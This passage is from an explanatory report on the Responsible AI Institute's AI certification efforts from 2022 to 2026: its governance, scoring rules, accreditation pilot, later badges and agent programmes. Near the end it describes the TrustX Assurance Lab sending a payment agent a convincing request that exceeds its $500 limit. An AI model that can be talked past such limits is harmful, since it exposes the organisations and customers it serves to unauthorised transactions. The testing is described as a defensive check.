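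Four of the five board members from before the name change were still serving in June 2022. Miriam Vogel, head of the nonprofit EqualAI, had replaced the fifth, Firth-Butterfield. The white paper lists Ghosh only as a professor at the University of Texas and Saxena only as executive chairman of the Institute, so they may have left CognitiveScale by then. Sanchez was still CognitiveScale's chief technology officer.

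The Institute counted four of its five directors as independent on its tax return for the year to August 2022. But independence on Form 990 mainly depends on whether the charity pays a director or does business with them, so someone who runs an AI company that might apply for the mark can still qualify.

The Institute also had some small, direct business ties to Saxena. The following year it paid $14,400 to a company called TrustWise for programme services and reported the payment as a transaction involving Saxena, according to Siviq. The payment was a little over 1% of the Institute's spending. The Institute's secretary, who was also its operations director, worked for Saxena as an executive assistant and for several organisations he owned. The Institute disclosed all this and had a conflict of interest policy.

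This matters for a certifier because vendors may prefer weaker criteria. Suppose that a vendor's product explains its decisions, but often inaccurately. The vendor would prefer a criterion that requires a system to give explanations over one that requires them to be correct. The weaker criterion could be adopted without anyone cheating, because it may seem more practical to people who build such products. CognitiveScale also took part in the pilot, so it was helping to test criteria for products like its own.

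Money is a second source of pressure, because a certifier that fails a member's system may lose the member. There is no evidence that the Institute's directors or members bent the criteria in their own favour, but customers cannot easily check this themselves, and the mark was meant to spare them from checking.

The Institute's plan to have other organisations carry out the certification was a partial answer. Saxena and Sanchez would then have no part in deciding whether a particular system passed. This is a real safeguard, but it does not help if the criteria are too weak, because even an honest auditor would have to apply them. The auditors would also have had their own interests. EY and Deloitte, which sell audits and advice, were both in the pilot, and firms like them could profit from a certification that requires auditors.

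The Institute also had a Working Council to approve its criteria, chaired by Craig Shank, a former vice-president for standards at Microsoft. In 2022 the Council was formally reviewing the documents for the first scheme, on automated lending. The white paper calls the Council an "arm's length internal approval body". An internal body can be at arm's length if its members have fixed terms and the board cannot overrule or remove them, but the white paper sets out no such rules and names no member except the chair.

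The best argument for having practitioners help write the criteria is that people who have built lending systems know where the data goes wrong and which checks a busy team will skip. The Institute's working groups show both the benefit and the risk of involving them. An executive from Workday, which sells human resources software, co-chaired the human resources group with a McGill University academic, and an American Express employee co-chaired the lending group with an ethics consultant. The Institute also consulted civil society groups on the lending scheme and thanked a researcher from Consumer Reports.

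This is a good argument for having companies in the working groups, but a much weaker one for having them on the board. The Institute could have consulted the same engineers and lenders while giving most board seats to people with no stake in selling AI.

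## The certification programme and what followed, 2022 to 2026

In June 2022 the Responsible AI Institute published the rules of its certification programme. It planned to certify individual AI systems, such as one bank's lending software, and to leave the audits to other organisations. According to *The Responsible AI Certification Program White Paper* (2022), auditors would ask 89 questions about a system and require documents to support the answers. The questions came under six dimensions, divided into 20 sub-dimensions.

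| Dimension | Sub-dimensions | What auditors would look at |
|---|---|---|
| Systems operations | 5 | Quality of the data; human involvement; whether the model suits its purpose |
| Explainability and interpretability | 4 | Whether people learn that AI was involved, why it reached a result and how to appeal |
| Accountability | 2 | Oversight by the organisation and the team; records of design choices |
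| Consumer protection | 3 | Privacy; possible harm to individuals; what the company tells them |
| Bias and fairness | 3 | Effects of bias; training; testing |
| Robustness | 3 | Changes in the data; edge cases; plans for failures |

### How a system would pass

Each answer earned 0, 1, 3 or 5 points, which the Institute labelled "needs improvement", "satisfactory", "good" and "excellent", though some questions had a maximum of 3. To pass, a system needed at least half the available points in every dimension. Its overall percentage determined its level: Certified from 50%, Silver from 60%, Gold from 70% and Platinum from 80%. Bonus questions could raise the score of a system that had already passed, but could not make a failing system pass.

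The label "Satisfactory" was odd for one point out of five, because a system that earned only that on every question would score 20% and fail.

The Responsible AI Institute's *Responsible AI Certification Program Scheme Document (Sample)* (2022) contains eight of the questions, in a version for human resources software, such as a program that ranks job applicants. One question covers who provides and modifies the system. An in-house system that the team can modify earns 5 points, and a modifiable system from a third party earns 3. Another covers how much human support the system has. Full support for every aspect earns 5 points, some support for every aspect earns 3, and some support for most aspects earns 1.

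If recruiters check most steps but not all, the employer gets 3 points for the first question and 1 for the second, for a total of 4 out of 10. If these were the only questions in the dimension, the system would fail. If the recruiters also took part in the remaining steps, it would score 6 out of 10 and pass.

The auditor would check the answer against documents on where and how much people take part. These would show whether recruiters had a role, but not necessarily whether they ever disagreed with the software. The bottom of the scale is also strange, because a system with no human support for most aspects earns one point, the same as a system with some. A team with an expert in employment discrimination gets full marks on the sample's only question about bias and fairness, whatever the software does to applicants.

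The published rules set no minimum for the sub-dimensions. Suppose the three sub-dimensions on bias and fairness were worth 10 points each, and a company scored 8 for bias impacts, 8 for training and 0 for testing. It would pass the dimension with 16 out of 30, or 53%. If it also scored 80% in each of the other five dimensions, and all six had equal weight, it would score about 76% overall and earn Gold without any points for bias testing. The real weights might have prevented this, but outsiders could not check, because the Institute had published only the eight sample questions.

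*The Responsible AI Certification Program Guidebook* (2022) would require companies to be recertified every year after the audit, usually by the same firm, and a system that failed would lose the mark for at least six months. A company that put the logo on its website would have to describe the certified system and explain that the mark did not cover its other AI systems.

Only the company could dispute a result, and it would win automatically if the auditors took more than 120 days to decide. The guidebook has no procedure for complaints from people such as rejected loan applicants, which is surprising because companies earn points in the sample for letting users report harm. The Institute would, however, suspend the mark if a government regulator clearly linked the system to illegal or harmful activity.

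### The lending case

The Institute developed its first scheme, for automated lending, with an unnamed financial institution over about a year. It first documented the system's purpose, task, data, model and context, then listed the ways the system could cause harm. One risk was that an opaque system would make it harder for customers to spot errors in their eligibility, the amount of a loan or its price. For example, a borrower might pay a higher interest rate because of a wrong income figure and never learn which figure the system had used.

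The Institute checked its list with lending practitioners, civil society groups, lawyers and engineers. It then adapted the questions, scoring and required evidence to lending, with advice from experts. By May 2022 it had an assessment, a guidebook and a scheme guide for its internal council to review.

Meanwhile, the financial institution had created a governance structure for responsible AI and adopted common processes and tools. It had also expanded its model risk management, the function that checks a bank's statistical models, to cover responsible AI. These changes could improve many systems at once. But the white paper does not report any change to the lending system itself or any effect on applicants, which is what a certificate would cover.

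### How the accreditation pilot ended

In June 2022 the Standards Council of Canada, the national accreditation body, was still reviewing the mark that the Institute had called "accredited" a year earlier. A joint review with the American National Standards Institute and the United Kingdom Accreditation Service was to follow. Yet in *RAI Institute Launches First-of-Its-Kind AI Certification Pilot*, an announcement from about the same time, the Institute wrote as if its programme were already based partly on that joint review.

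In the guidebook, the Institute used "accredited" differently. It wrote that it "trains and accredits auditors" itself, so an auditor could become accredited by completing the Institute's courses.

In spring 2023, the Standards Council appeared likely to approve the scheme by the summer, after which EY and other accredited firms could license it to certify lenders, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *First Independent Certification of Responsible AI Launches* (2023). The article reported that EY was already using the Institute's assessment on automated lending at ATB Financial, a bank in Alberta.

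The Standards Council of Canada's *AI accreditation pilot lessons learned report* (2024) gives a different account. EY assessed ATB's overall management of AI using a draft of ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for organisations that build, buy or use AI. The Institute itself used its own scheme to assess "Next Best Conversation", a system that recommends what bank staff should discuss with a customer and was not for lending.

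The Institute had a testing partner, Fairly AI, but no formal auditor. ATB was a member of the Institute and had built its responsible AI practice with the Institute's support, according to the Institute's *Responsible AI Certification Scheme Successfully Piloted with SCC, ATB and FAIRLY AI*. The Institute was not allowed to coach ATB during the assessment, which reduced the conflict of interest. But it was still assessing a member against the Institute's own criteria, whereas the 2022 plan would have given the assessment to an outside firm.

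The case was also fairly easy, because ATB's system counted as low-risk and the required scores reflected this. The trial led the Institute to remove or change only about five of roughly 100 questions.

The system received a "provisional" certification. The Institute gave no score or level and did not explain what ATB would need to do to get a full certificate. There is no known accredited certificate under the Institute's scheme, and no known decision by the Standards Council to approve the scheme.

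The Standards Council considered the pilot a success because of what the participants learned. ATB completed the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, the Canadian government questionnaire that accompanies Casovan's Directive, before and after working towards the draft standard, and its mitigation score went up. This is weak evidence that the standard reduces risk, because there was no comparison company and EY had helped ATB improve as well as assessing it, whereas the certifier in a normal audit would only assess.

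EY and ATB had the most trouble establishing whether they had found all the bank's AI. Some could be inside ordinary purchased software, or used by teams that nobody thinks of as AI developers. Certifying one system at a time does not help with this, because a bank cannot submit a system it does not know it has.

The Standards Council then built a full accreditation programme for ISO/IEC 42001. By September 2025 it had accredited its first certifier, MHM Advisory, according to *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness* (Sartoretto, 2025). An auditor who certifies a company under the standard has approved its policies, roles and risk controls, but has not certified that any particular lending system is fair. Sartoretto, who works for the Standards Council, writes that the standard is intentionally general, and that organisations in riskier settings should combine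 it with sector-specific schemes that have testable criteria. The Institute's lending scheme was an attempt at such a scheme, so the idea still looks sound even though the scheme's accreditation seems to have stalled.

### Casovan's case and the missing market

On *MIT Sloan Management Review*'s responsible AI panel, Casovan said she did not believe that most companies had strong programmes for any type of AI. She agreed in theory that mature programmes reduce failures, but said the real answer was "It depends", because there was no globally adopted definition or framework. The Institute reported in *New York Times quotes RAI Institute's Executive Director Ashley Casovan* that her comments to the newspaper, for an article about bias in hiring, had highlighted the need for independent assessments.

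She was especially doubtful about AI that companies buy from others. She said the industry had no standard for handling it, and that buyers and developers had to settle who was liable, how to evaluate the vendor, and what documents and monitoring to require.

Certification could save some of this work, because one auditor could examine a software vendor's evidence for, say, 50 banks that might otherwise each have to question the vendor. Alyssa Lefaivre Škopac, then the Institute's director of partnerships, told the Cybersecurity Law Report that suppliers wanted independent verification so that they could show confidence in a system without sharing a lot of private information.

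The saving is smaller if a system's risks depend heavily on where and how a company uses it, as Casovan also argued. A lending model that works well for one bank's customers may be inaccurate for another's, so the second bank would still need to do its own testing.

Casovan and Var Shankar, who succeeded her at the Institute in 2023, contributed to the Certification Working Group's April 2024 report. The report described the AI certification system as "almost ready but not running yet". Its most basic criticism was that nobody with enough authority had decided what certification should achieve. Early standards described how organisations should make decisions, but often left open whether the aim was safety, trustworthiness, efficiency or profit. The group wanted governments to set the objectives because, unlike standards committees, they have democratic legitimacy.

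Demand was another problem, because auditors would not invest in training and tools unless they expected customers. The group thought governments could create demand by requiring certification for high-risk uses, or by favouring certified systems when they bought AI. Some contributors had a commercial interest in this advice, since EY and the AI assurance company Armilla stood to gain from a larger market. The report also presented Armilla's AI warranties as a useful complement to certification. But the diagnosis fits what happened to the Institute, which had 18 corporate members in spring 2023 and had run "dozens" of workshops using its assessment. Companies were willing to get private advice on their weaknesses, but no customer or regulator required them to get the mark.

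The group also explained why AI is hard to certify. Developers keep updating it, its performance can get worse as the data changes, and its results are often probabilistic. Many products combine models from several suppliers, and there was no agreement on what each supplier had to prove to an auditor. The Institute's scheme dealt with change mainly through yearly recertification. Its guidebook's policies did not require a new audit if a company replaced the model a month after passing.

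### Casovan leaves

The Responsible AI Institute (2023) announced on 12 October 2023 that its new executive director was Shankar, a former corporate lawyer who had led its policy and delivery work since March 2022. Casovan would stay on the governing board. Saxena credited her with "developing workable governance for data, AI and open source tools".

Casovan became managing director of the AI Governance Center at the IAPP, the privacy professionals' association. Her work there shifted from certifying systems to training people, and she said the profession had to grow as fast as the technology. She still thought the Canadian Directive was sound, but noted that its drafters had not foreseen tools like ChatGPT, which cause different harms and need different safeguards.

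Shankar did not stay long. By September 2024 the Standards Council's report listed both him and Casovan as former executive directors, and by February 2025 Jeff Easley, the Institute's general manager, was its spokesman.

### From certification to badges

On 19 February 2025, after a six-month review, the Institute announced what it called a "bold strategic shift". In *From Policy to Practice* (2025), it wrote that it was expanding beyond policy advocacy into AI-driven tools, verification, badges and benchmarks. Its reasons included the spread of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, and weaker regulation. President Trump had revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI, and the EU had withdrawn a proposed AI liability law.

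The slogan was misleading about the Institute's past, because AI Global had been promising practical tools since 2019. The bigger change was from certification to other products. The announcement lists six "agents" and does not mention the 2022 scheme. The agents include ones to monitor risks, help write company policies and attack AI systems to find weaknesses. Another would verify what a company's AI costs, which has little to do with responsible AI, and the sixth was really a research service.

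The Institute also wanted to help companies automate verification against ISO/IEC 42001, the EU's AI Act and the AI risk framework from NIST, the American standards agency. Less than a year earlier, the Certification Working Group had warned that people were misusing guidance as a basis for formal assessments, and had named NIST's framework as one whose purpose needed to be clear. A company can use such guidance to find gaps, but it is harder to say what would count as passing an assessment based on it.

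In 2026 the chipmaker AMD earned the Responsible AI Institute's Organizational AI Governance Verification Badge. The Institute says the badge recognises companies that have completed an independent evaluation of how they build accountability, risk management and ethical standards into their work. Blackbaud, which makes software for nonprofits and schools, also earned badges from the Institute.

AMD's badge therefore covers how the company governs AI, not whether a particular AMD product is safe or fair. The Institute had listed AMD as a member in February 2025, so it was giving the badge to one of its own supporters. The table compares the badge with other forms of assurance.

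| | What it covers | Who assesses it | Who checks the assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Institute's certification, as planned in 2022 | One AI system | An outside auditing firm | A national accreditation body, once it approved the scheme |
| ATB's provisional certification | One AI system | The Institute, with help from Fairly AI | Nobody, although the Standards Council oversaw the pilot |
| AMD's badge | A company's governance of AI | The Institute awards it after what it calls an independent evaluation | No known accreditation body |
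| Accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | An organisation's management of AI | An accredited certifier, such as MHM Advisory | The Standards Council or a similar body |

The evaluation behind a badge may still be careful and useful, but customers have only the Institute's assurance that it is. Jose Costa of MHM Advisory, which sells accredited certificates, made the same point to Sartoretto about cheap, non-accredited ones.

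The Institute has recently concentrated on AI agents. It launched TrustX Health in Britain in December 2025 and TrustX for Finance in June 2026, which Bulusu (2026) reported in *Responsible AI Institute launches autonomous agent sandbox*. The Institute says the finance programme classifies agents by their autonomy, authority, reach and persistence, then applies stricter controls to riskier ones. An executive from the British bank NatWest chairs the programme, and one from U.S. Bank leads a working group. As in 2022, people from companies that may use the technology are helping to write the rules for it. In *Practical support for responsible AI governance*, the Institute advertises that other organisations can license the TrustX controls and offer their own clients "RAI Institute-confirmed assurance".

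On 10 November 2026 the Responsible AI Institute (2026) announced the TrustX Assurance Lab, which tests whether agents stay within defined boundaries. For example, if a bank lets an agent make payments of up to $500, a tester can send the agent a convincing request for $5,000 and see whether the bank's controls block the payment. That would be better evidence than a document stating that the limit exists, which is roughly what an auditor would have collected under the 2022 scheme. The Institute calls the lab independent and vendor-neutral, but no public results are known yet. If it publishes only the successes, outsiders will struggle to tell how demanding the tests are.
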